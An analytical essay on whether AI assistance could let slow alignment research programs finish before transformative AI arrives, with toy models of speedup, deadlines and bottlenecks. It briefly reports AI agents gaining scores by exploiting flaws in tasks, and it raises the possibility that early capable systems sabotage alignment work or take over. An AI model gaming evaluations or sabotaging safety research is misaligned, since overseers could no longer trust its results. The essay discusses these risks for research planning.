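# AI-accelerated alignment research and the chance of finishing before transformative AI

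## Slow alignment programs and the argument from AI assistance

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Capabilities research tries to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost. Some alignment projects take weeks. For example, a team might measure how often a model deceives its users, change the training and measure again. Other projects belong to a research program, a longer line of connected work towards a goal that would be useful to reach, such as a theory of how trained networks generalise (how they behave on inputs unlike the ones they learned from). Theoretical programs, which advance mainly through definitions, arguments and proofs rather than experiments on current models, tend to be slow. Few people work on them, and nobody can say with much confidence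 how many more years they need.

Alignment researchers may not have those years. Some researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, to arrive soon. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in roughly two to three years, according to Tom Reed's 2026 write-up of an interview with him. The arrival of transformative AI acts as a deadline for alignment research, because most of the research's value depends on finishing before then. The people about to train the first transformative system are the ones who most need a theory of what training puts into a network. If they go ahead without it and the system pursues something they did not intend, they may no longer be able to correct it, and a proof published two years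 later will not help them. A late result could still have some value, since the first systems might happen to behave well and their successors would still need aligning.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, has already acted on this reasoning. Its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's leaders had become more doubtful that technical alignment work "will have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was nine years, which still looked too short.

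One reply to this pessimism is that the AI progress that brings the deadline closer also produces AI systems that could do the remaining research. Research would then go fastest just before the deadline, so a program that looks hopeless at today's speed might still finish. The strength of this reply depends heavily on what work a slow program has left.

### Two slow programs

Agent foundations is the study of what an ideal agent is and how it decides. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and picks the button presses that score highest. Existing theory describes agents like him well. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot carry an accurate model of it, and her own decision is part of what she would have to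 model. Every real AI system is in Emmy's position, and no one has a comparable theory for agents like her.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that reasons by proof ends up choosing the worse of two options. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the five if it can prove that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Now consider the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a false condition implies anything. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and by Löb's theorem, a statement that provably has this property is itself provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.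 Its reasoning lacks a sound account of what *would* happen if it did something it is not going to do. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) writes that researchers in the field are still working out which mathematical objects to study, and that he cannot see how experiments would help. A critic replies that people and current AI models are both available as test cases, and that a theory that applies to neither may not apply to the first dangerous systems.

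Singular learning theory starts from real learning machines. It concerns the loss landscape of a network, the surface that gives the network's error on its data for every possible setting of its parameters, and how the geometry of that surface governs what the network learns. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed the theory over more than two decades. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to alignment. Two networks can do equally well on the training data and still compute their answers in different ways, so that they behave differently in new situations. Suppose one solution, u, is simple and misaligned, and another, v, is complex and does what the developers wanted. To a good approximation, a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples scores the region around a solution w by

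n · ℓ(w) + λ(w) · log n

and favours the region with the lower score. Here ℓ is the average loss per example and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is low where the landscape forms a broad, flat basin. The simple solution therefore wins as long as

n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)).

In a made-up example where v has 0.01 lower loss than the misaligned solution but 10 higher complexity, the learner favours the misaligned solution until it has trained on about 9,100 examples. Even data that specifies the intended behaviour perfectly can therefore produce different behaviour if there is too little of it.

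This result is still far from being a tool that developers could use. Most of the theorems cover Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce error. Some evidence suggests that the theory partly carries over. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others on transformers, the type of network behind language models, in which training first approached a simple, general solution and only later settled on a complex one that memorised the data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists several more supporting studies in its background section. Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty because the model learns from the results of its own actions, and so helps determine its own training data.

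### Three kinds of work

Research can be divided into three kinds by how people tell good work from bad. In experiments with a measurable result, researchers choose a measure in advance, such as the share of test conversations in which a model lies, and see whether it changes. In mathematics with a checkable proof, they state a claim precisely, and a reader or a proof-checking program can check the argument line by line. Conceptual work means choosing the questions, definitions and measures, and judging whether a result bears on real systems. Researchers can check this work at the time only through more thought and argument. This division adapts one from Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which groups mathematics with the experimental sciences and counts attempts to formalise agency as conceptual.

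Singular learning theory involves all three kinds of work. Estimating the local learning coefficient of a trained network is an experiment, and deriving the formula above is mathematics. Whether a low coefficient is related to misalignment in a system people would deploy is a conceptual question that no theorem settles. Agent foundations has almost no experiments. The proof that the agent takes the five is short enough for a competent logician to check in an afternoon, but the open problem is to define "would have" correctly, and there is no known answer to check a proposed definition against. So a program's current speed is a poor guide to how much AI could help it. AI could do more for a program that has a backlog of well-posed conjectures than for one that still has to formulate them.

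### Where the idea came from

The best-known proposal for handing alignment research to AI systems is *Alignment MVP*, which Jan Leike published in March 2022 while on OpenAI's alignment team. MVP stands for "minimal viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest useful version of a product. Leike suggested that people might never solve the whole alignment problem themselves and would not need to. They could instead build an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. It would not have to be cleverer than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike also found it much easier to recognise a promising idea than to have one, and asked what the best of a million ideas sampled from a future language model would look like. He saw talent as the field's main bottleneck and argued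 that automation would let an organisation turn computing power into alignment progress.

The plan became company policy that August, when OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the aim of off-loading almost all the cognitive labour of alignment research to AI systems, with human researchers moving from producing research to reviewing it. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team would have 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. It planned to use AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, to search automatically for bad behaviour in the resulting model, and to test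 the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods detected them.

According to the explainer *What is superalignment?*, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers had left. The team had lasted less than one of its four planned years, which run out in July 2027. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists no named successor to the team. But *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that using AI systems to align their successors is now a central part of the stated plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

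Leike and OpenAI were thinking mostly of experimental work that resembles ordinary machine learning. Vladimir Nesov extended the idea to slow theoretical work in 2025, arguing that people should start long programs so that AI researchers can finish them. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others launched in June 2026, is now investing heavily in automating theoretical research. It brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. In August it announced a grant of $160 million. Its founders write that automated alignment research is possible, "if not necessarily in time".

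### The argument and its weak points

Applied to a slow program, the argument has four premises.

1. AI systems get better at research as they near transformative capability, so strong research help exists before the deadline.
2. Some of that help goes to alignment research.
3. A slow program can use it: AI systems can do the work that remains, and people can tell when they have done it well.
4. Much of the program's progress therefore comes late, but still before the deadline.

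The fourth claim does not strictly follow from the other three, because it also depends on the period of fast research lasting long enough. This condition is easy to overlook when the argument is summarized in one sentence.

A common doubt is that AI will be able to help with alignment only once it is already dangerous. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. That would undermine premise 1, because it would leave no useful stretch of time between the first real help and the danger. The doubt is now somewhat weaker for mathematics and experiments. Resolution's founders point to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and to an AI system's refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and neither required a transformative system. The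 doubt remains for conceptual work, because the founders say the best human researchers are still better at knowing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run.

Others doubt premise 2, that companies will use the help for alignment. According to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small share of them to alignment. They might do the same with human-level AI. A commenter replies that a constant share, say 5%, might be enough, since the alignment workforce would grow more powerful as the problem grew harder. This reply has some merit, because the premise requires only that companies use *some* of the help for alignment. A theoretical program can also buy AI labour with philanthropic money, as Resolution plans to do, provided that the companies sell access to their best models. Resolution's founders expect that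 some of those models will not be widely available for significant periods.

The objection to premise 3 is that people cannot judge the work. An early commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* warned that selecting for research that looks promising to a human reviewer introduces its own distortions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the problem arises even when AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Automating them could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong. The objection is strongest for conceptual work, so it applies more to agent foundations than to singular learning theory.

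Leike himself raised a doubt about timing, which bears on premise 4. A system very similar to his alignment assistant might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress, bringing the deadline closer while the program was still catching up. He replied that machine learning research would probably be automated anyway, so building the assistant would not change the overall pace. This answers the objection that the assistant would make things worse, but it does not show that there will be enough time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum presents the dispute as a dialogue. Bob fears that there will be too little time because AI systems will automate AI research. Alice replies that the same systems could speed up alignment work by a similar amount, or by more if a shortage of computing power holds back capabilities research. If both speed up equally, an alignment program gets as much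 done before the deadline as it would have if AI had accelerated neither, which answers Bob's fear. But a program that was already too slow to finish in time will still be too slow unless alignment work speeds up more than capabilities research.

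## How acceleration changes the chance of finishing in time

In that comparison, AI speeds up both kinds of research, so the deadline moves during the program. The effect of AI help on the program is easier to see if the deadline is fixed. Suppose transformative AI arrives T years from now, where T is unknown but doesn't depend on alignment research or the AI help it receives.

### A deadline that stays put

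The program has W years of work left at today's speed. Without AI help it makes one year of progress in each calendar year, so it finishes in time if

T ≥ W.

Now suppose that AI systems multiply the program's speed by m during the last L years before the deadline. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a tenfold speedup as a field making in one year the progress that would take it ten years with current tools. Such a speedup does not require full automation, since AI systems might take over only the most laborious tasks or make the research better instead of quicker.

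The program makes T − L years of progress before the fast period begins and mL years of progress during it. Together that is

(T − L) + mL = T + (m − 1)L,

so the program finishes in time if

T + (m − 1)L ≥ W.

The help therefore has the same effect as a deadline (m − 1)L years later. Two years at ten times the speed are worth a delay of 18 years. They are not worth 20, because the program would have made two years of progress in that time anyway. (If transformative AI arrives in less than L years, the fast period is already under way and the program gets only mT years of progress.)

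A short, very fast period can add as much progress as a longer, slower one. One year at 19 times today's speed also adds 18 years, as do six months at 37 times. The multiplier can also vary. If AI systems triple the program's speed for a year and then raise it to 21 times today's speed for another year, they add 2 + 20 = 22 years, the same as two years at 12 times. The Effective Altruism Forum essay likewise calls its own tenfold threshold arbitrary and says that cumulative progress is what matters.

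### Why a little more speed can matter so much

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an alignment research program has 30 years of work left. Transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving in 5 years, a 50% chance of arriving in 10 and a 25% chance of arriving in 40. AI systems speed up the program for the last two years before transformative AI arrives. The table shows how many years of progress the program could make by then.

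| Arrival | Chance of this arrival date | No AI help | m = 10 | m = 12 | m = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 5 | 23 | 27 | 31 |
| 10 years | 50% | 10 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
| 40 years | 25% | 40 | 58 | 62 | 66 |
| Chance of reaching 30 | | 25% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Without AI acceleration, the program finishes only if transformative AI takes 40 years, which has a 25% chance. At ten times the speed, it gets much further in the other two cases but still falls short in both, so the chance of finishing stays at 25%. At 12 times the speed, it also finishes in the ten-year case, the most likely of the three, and the chance rises to 75%. This increase happens at a speedup of exactly m = 11, where the ten-year case reaches the required 30 years of work (10 + 20 = 30). The chance rises again at m = 13.5, where the five-year case also reaches 30 (5 + 25 = 30), and at higher speeds the program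 finishes in all three cases.

In this example, the program will probably fail if AI systems speed it up by a factor of 10 and probably succeed if they speed it up by a factor of 12. Nobody can predict a theoretical program's speedup that precisely today, so its chance of finishing in time is hard to forecast.

The example also separates the value of the program from the value of AI's help. If transformative AI takes 40 years, the program is certain to finish, but AI adds nothing because the work is done in year 30, eight years before the fast period begins. At m = 12, the whole benefit of AI comes from the ten-year case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on making AI go well, recommends considering separately how probable an arrival date is and how much a strategy would achieve if that date were right. For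 a funder who believed the invented numbers, the five-year case would contribute nothing at m = 12, however much it worried them.

Part of the abruptness comes from treating research as all or nothing. In the table, a program that has done 28 of its 30 years of work counts as a failure, just like one that has done five. This is roughly fair for some programs, since half a definition of what an agent "would have" done is of little use to an engineer. Singular learning theory might be different, because a better way of estimating a network's complexity could be useful long before anyone had a full theory of how networks generalise. For a program whose partial results are useful, the 18 years of progress that AI adds at m = 10 have some value even though the chance of finishing has not changed.

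The rest of the abruptness comes from using only three possible dates and a known value of W. Suppose instead that the remaining work is equally likely to be 20, 30 or 60 years. The chance of finishing is then about 17% without help, 42% at m = 10, 67% at m = 12 and 75% at m = 14. The tenfold speedup, which made no difference when W was known, now more than doubles the chance because it lets the program finish in time when the work turns out to be easier than expected. Going from 12 to 14 adds less than it did before, because no speedup of that size can complete 60 years of work before an early deadline.

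Spreading out the arrival dates has a similar effect. In general, the program finishes if T is at least W − (m − 1)L, so the more likely transformative AI is to arrive just before that cutoff, the more a small increase in speed helps. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay in favour of wide forecasts, puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Full automation would presumably start the fast period, so if it comes S years from now, the program makes S + mL years of progress before the deadline. With 30 years of work and a two-year fast period, the chance of finishing on this forecast no longer jumps but still climbs steeply, from 50% at m = 12.5 to 75% at m = 13.75.

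### Finishing early enough to be useful

Even when the accelerated program succeeds, it finishes very late. With m = 12 and the first transformative system arriving in ten years, the program has done eight years of work when the fast period begins and has 22 left. At 12 years of progress per year, the remaining work takes one year and ten months, so the theory is complete two months before the system arrives.

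Developers would need longer than that to turn a theory into a training method and test it. Suppose that this takes them d years, that AI does not shorten it, and that it has to fit in before the deadline. Research then has to stop d years early, at its fastest, and each year lost costs m years of progress. The condition becomes

T + (m − 1)L − md ≥ W.

If developers need six months to apply the research, the program in the ten-year case loses six years of progress. It ends with 26 years instead of 32 and fails. To succeed, it would need a multiplier of about 14.7 instead of 11. Assuming that AI cannot help with the application is pessimistic, since testing a training method is mostly experimental work and AI systems may be good at it. But the effect is large enough that a program expecting a late burst of progress should not plan to spend that whole period on research.

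### How much work is left

The condition is only as reliable as the estimate of W, and few people have tried to estimate it. Apart Research's *Safety timelines* (2022) describes a meeting in London at which 14 people interested in AI safety drew their forecasts for artificial general intelligence on a whiteboard. When they were asked to do the same for solving the alignment problem, very few had thought about it. Those who gave a date settled on around 2037, 15 years away. A commenter suggested a less subjective method, which was to find past research proposals that were about as mathematical, applied and well funded as alignment, for instance in old grants from American science and defence agencies, and see how long the work took. Apart replied that it was already looking at how long mathematical problems take from statement to solution. Such records would help most with theoretical programs,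 where current researchers have little other evidence.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from 2026, instead counts person-years. Its rough estimates, which came from language models, are 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for two centuries of safety work on steam engines and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program. The essay rates alignment as harder than steam engines and probably easier than Apollo. That gives a range for W whose upper end is more than a hundred times the lower, which matters more than any plausible error in m.

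The essay's guess is that the field is about 10% of the way to a solution, or perhaps 20% leaving aside the laborious detailed work. The field grows by about 20% a year, so in five years its total work will be roughly two and a half times what it is today, which would bring it to 25% or 50%. The hope is for at least five years before artificial general intelligence, with alignment finished by then, so the essay concludes that the field is not on track. Growth of 50% a year would still leave it at about 40% or 80%.

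The essay does not calculate how much AI would have to speed up the field, but its figures make an estimate possible. Starting from 10%, the field reaches about 17% after three years of normal growth, and the following two years add 8 percentage points. To reach 100% by the end of the fifth year, AI systems would have to multiply the output of those last two years by about 11. Starting from 20%, they would have to multiply it by a little over four. The required speedup therefore depends heavily on the starting percentage, which the essay calls a gut feeling. The calculation also assumes that every person-year across the field counts equally. Extra ordinary person-years may do very little for agent foundations, where a handful of people are looking for the right definitions.

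### Acceleration and correlation

If an alignment research program is slow, a correlation between its finish date and the arrival of transformative AI by itself lowers its chance of finishing first. People sometimes cite this correlation as a reason for optimism about AI-assisted research, since faster AI progress would bring both dates forward and slower progress would delay both.

Let R be the time until the research is finished and A the time until transformative AI arrives. Suppose that the two are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that any weighted sum of them does too. Their means are μR and μA, their standard deviations are σR and σA, and ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if they have no linear relation and 1 if they move in perfect step. The program finishes in time if the gap A − R is positive. This gap is also normal, with mean μA − μR and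 variance σA² + σR² − 2ρσAσR, so

P(R < A) = Φ( (μA − μR) / √(σA² + σR² − 2ρσAσR) ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Correlation appears only under the square root, where it makes the gap less variable. Suppose, again only for illustration, that transformative AI is 10 years away on average, with a standard deviation of 8 years, and that the research takes 30 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The research then finishes 20 years late on average. If the two dates are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 12.8 years, and the research has a 6% chance of finishing first. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation falls to about 8.2 years and the chance to below 1%.

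A research program that is expected to finish after the deadline depends on an unusually late deadline together with unusually quick research. That combination is less likely if the deadline and the time the research takes are positively correlated. Similarly, a traveller who expects to reach the station 20 minutes after the train has left can still catch it if the train is late and the journey is quick, but this rarely happens if snow delays the traveller whenever it delays the train.

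If the average research time falls from 30 years to 12 and the correlation stays at 0.6, the chance of finishing before transformative AI rises from under 1% to about 40%.

| Average research time (μR) | Chance with ρ = 0 | Chance with ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 6% | 0.8% |
| 12 years | 44% | 40% |
| 8 years | 56% | 60% |

Correlation still hurts slightly at 12 years, because the research is two years late on average. It helps only once the research is likely to come first, as in the bottom row, because the two dates then tend to move together and the research is less likely to finish late.

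The cut from 30 years to 12 saves the same 18 years that a program gains from two years at ten times the speed. In the example with three arrival dates, those 18 years did not change the chance of finishing. Here they raise it about fiftyfold, because the arrival date and the research time both vary smoothly, and in many combinations the research would otherwise finish less than 18 years late. Neither result is a good guide to the real size of the effect. The bell curve for the arrival date even puts about 11% of its probability in the past. The direction of correlation's effect is more reliable than any of the percentages.

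Acceleration makes the finishing dates of alignment research correlate with the arrival date of transformative AI. The programs that finish in time only because of AI help all finish during the fast period shortly before the deadline, so their finishing dates closely follow the arrival date. But the dates can also be correlated for reasons that don't help any program finish in time. A financial crisis that cut spending on all AI research would delay both transformative AI and alignment research, and a program that was 20 years late would still be about 20 years late. Someone who argues from correlation therefore still has to show that AI help shortens the research.

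For its *Safety timelines* calculation, Apart Research took 2037 as the average date for a solution to alignment, with a standard deviation of ten years chosen purely for illustration. It drew dates at random from this curve and from a public Metaculus forecast of artificial general intelligence, and alignment came first about 59% of the time. Drawing the two dates separately treats them as independent, which is hard to defend if AI systems help with the research or if alignment methods also make AI more capable. If both forecasts were bell curves, a positive correlation would have raised the 59%, because alignment was already more likely to come first. The same correlation would lower the chances of a program that most people expect to be decades late.

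### The argument applied to interpretability

Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex), who has worked at FAR.AI and Apollo Research, has made the argument in words for his own field, interpretability. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained network, and those in the mechanistic branch look for the concepts and computations that the network itself uses. Heimersheim had heard people say that fundamental work of this kind should get lower priority if transformative AI is near, because it will take decades to produce useful results and there isn't that much time left.

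Heimersheim replies that these people have forgotten why they expect transformative AI so soon: they expect AI systems to automate AI research. If that happens, decades of research time will fit into months or years, and interpretability researchers can use that time as well. He expects interpretability to be about as easy to automate as other AI research, or easier, because a shortage of hardware holds it back less. Its progress should then speed up about as much as capabilities progress, which would cancel the effect of the earlier deadline. He is referring to new fundamental approaches, such as theories of how networks carry out more computations than they have neurons, rather than to scaling up existing tools.

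In the terms used above, the people he is answering compare T with W, when they should compare T + (m − 1)L with W. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an early deadline because of automated research but assumes that interpretability will continue at human speed. It is weaker against someone who expects an early deadline for another reason, such as thinking that a few more rounds of scaling up today's methods will be enough. On that view T is small, but m is not necessarily large.

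Even decades of research progress may not be enough to finish the program. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in five years and that AI systems do 20 years' worth of interpretability research in the last six months. Including the four and a half years before that, the program makes 24.5 years of progress, which is enough if 20 years of work remain but not if 30 do. This is consistent with Heimersheim's conclusion that an early deadline caused by automation does not in itself make interpretability less useful. He also grants that interpretability might be quite hard and that some other work, such as methods for controlling untrusted AI systems, becomes more important when time is short.

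The condition still depends on T, however. For a given m and L, a deadline five years earlier means five fewer years of progress. One reply to Heimersheim similarly argues that long-term research does better with a distant deadline, because it then gets both the acceleration and the years before it. An earlier deadline does no harm only if it comes with a correspondingly larger speedup. The same reply tentatively suggests giving research that depends entirely on massive acceleration about a third as much priority if the deadline is perhaps less than three years away as if it is more than ten. In a comment on Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), which extended the argument to slow theoretical work, Charbel-Raphaël put the loss of usefulness nearer to a factor of ten. Both figures are personal judgements, but an earlier deadline does make a program less useful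 unless the speedup lets it finish with time to spare.

Heimersheim also assumes that AI systems can do the research. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a case study of interpretability, partly supports this assumption. It predicts automated progress that is relevant to safety, provided that AI systems can check the results automatically. But it argues that straightforward automation may help only with safety problems that have a well-specified objective, and that there is no good reason to expect the same for directions such as corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it) on a similar schedule. It is much easier to check a claim about which part of a network stores a fact than a claim about whether the network has the right goals.

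Another reply to Heimersheim points out that the AI systems, not people, would have the decades of research time. Human researchers would have a few months to follow what the systems had worked out, and would depend on the systems' advice about how to think about it. If the program is not finished until people understand the result, the multiplier for the whole program is lower than the one for the AI systems, because the human part of the work still runs at about its old speed.

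The length of the fast period, L, is at least as uncertain. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* suggests that current methods might allow a vast increase in alignment labour before AI systems have both the ability and the motive to take over. But if the first systems able to give a large speedup are already dangerous enough to sabotage the work, L is close to zero, and so is (m − 1)L for any realistic m.

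## How large the speedup can be and how long it lasts

The realistic size of m depends less on how fast AI systems work than on how much of a program they cannot do. Suppose that they can do a fraction f of the remaining work, counted in years at today's speed, and do it s times as fast as people. The rest takes as long as before. Work that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so the program speeds up by

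m = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. They use it to work out how much time they can save when only part of a calculation can run on many processors at once. The table shows the value of m it gives for a research program.

| Share of the work AI can do (f) | s = 10 | s = 100 | No limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
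| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI systems do 90% of the work a hundred times as fast as people, the program goes only about nine times as fast. In the earlier example with three arrival dates, the program needed a speedup of m = 12 to have a good chance. That requires leaving less than a twelfth of the work to people, so AI systems must do more than 91% of the work, however fast they are.

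The last few percentage points of f matter most. Raising f from 50% to 75% lifts the ceiling on m from 2 to 4, while raising it from 90% to 95% lifts the ceiling from 10 to 20. AI systems could therefore improve at research for years without much effect on a program's speed, and then speed it up a great deal within months. People can also raise f by finishing the parts AI is bad at before the fast period begins, because f describes only the work left at that point.

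Amdahl's law underestimates the possible speedup when fast work can replace slow work. For example, a team might run twenty quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated how much this happens at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of their work and could not replace any of the other half, code output could at most have doubled, because they would have had no use for more. Kwa infers that the elasticity of substitution is at least about 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily one kind of work replaces another, and it is zero when Amdahl's law holds exactly. At 0.5, the maximum speedup in Kwa's model is 1/(1 − f)² instead of 1/(1 − f), and a twelvefold speedup requires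 AI to do only about 71% of the work.

That estimate is for a company that trains models, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with its assumptions. Singular learning theory might have similar room for substitution, since researchers can measure the complexity of a network that no theorem covers yet. Agent foundations probably has less, because proving more lemmas does not make up for a missing definition of what an agent "would have" done.

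### Steps that have to follow one another

A high s can come from one AI system that works quickly or from many that work at once, but many systems help only if they can divide the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with production. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make at least twice as many goods, but if it doubles its research staff, it might get the same paper twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Today's engineers also couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before they know what to improve next.

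Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 30 years of work left. People or AI systems can freely divide 18 years of it among themselves, and the other 12 form a chain in which each result determines the next question. A million AI researchers could finish the divisible work almost at once. The chain would take 12 years divided by the speed of a single AI researcher relative to a human, so at three times human speed it would take four years, twice as long as the fast period in the earlier examples.

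AI systems do sequential work faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A speedup of that size shortens a series of dependent steps, but the series still takes time.

Theoretical programs probably have longer chains of sequential work than experimental ones. Hundreds of people can test a model's behaviour at the same time, but researchers looking for the right concepts may spend years building on a subtly wrong framework before anyone can see the flaw. Some of that delay is specific to humans, because it often takes a new generation of students who grew up with the old framework to reject it. Trammell points out that new copies of an AI system can start with everything earlier copies knew, without years of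 education, and expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

Copies of the same AI also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared blind spots matter little for a well-posed conjecture, where one successful attempt is enough, but they matter more when the whole group has to notice that its definition is wrong. Developers may eventually be able to train AI researchers that differ from one another more than people do, but Trammell considers today's lack of variety a severe limitation.

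### Computing power

AI researchers need chips to run on, and so do their experiments. Kwa uses a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, of how the two combine in AI companies:

overall speedup = (speedup of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

With a fixed amount of computing power, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the overall speed, and about 92 times as fast to increase it twelvefold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI progress without running into a shortage of computing power. This is some evidence against stricter limits and rules out the strictest, but a shortage could still appear at higher speeds.

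The exponents describe companies that spend heavily on experiments, so they are a poor fit for agent foundations, which involves almost no experiments. A theoretical program would mainly need computing power to run its AI researchers, which could still become expensive. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the price of computing power would rise steeply once AI labour became valuable enough to automate AI companies. His very rough estimate was that such a company would use a fifth of its computing power to run AI workers and three fifths for experiments, leaving few chips for outside customers.

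### People who have to follow the work

The extra decades of research time that Heimersheim expects would go to AI systems, not to people. How much this lowers m depends on how much people need to understand. Suppose people take one year to absorb results that would have taken them ten years to discover. If the program can't move on until they have absorbed them, it can go at most ten times as fast as today, even if the AI systems produce the results instantly.

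METR's work offers a small example of human checking as a bottleneck. To measure a new model, METR starts around a thousand runs on its test tasks, which in theory should take about a day. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so making the agent infinitely fast would save only about a day of that. The evaluation takes longer than the runs because staff have to repair broken tasks and restart runs, and several people review the runs in which the agent may have gained its score by exploiting a flaw in the task.

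OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed for its researchers still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Some work needs much less human attention. Once a proof-checking program has accepted a proof, researchers can use the theorem without following every line, as long as they understand what it states. They still have to judge whether the theorem describes the networks developers actually train. Research could go faster if AI systems made that judgement too, but then people would be relying on the systems whose alignment the research is supposed to establish.

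### Why a time horizon is not a speedup

The best-known measure of AI progress in research is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success on a task from the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

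Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At this pace, horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after a little over six more doublings, or about 22 months.

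The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, accounting for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also vary in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

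Even an exact time horizon would not be enough to calculate m. A horizon of 27 hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent takes, which might be one hour or ten, and someone may also have to check which attempts succeeded. Nor does it measure how much of a program consists of such tasks, which determines f. If another doubling of the horizon let AI systems do 65% of a program instead of 60%, the ceiling on m would rise only from 2.5 to about 2.9.

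METR's tasks also have clearer instructions and scoring than most research. The human times come from people who were new to each task, so an expert on a familiar project would often be quicker. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

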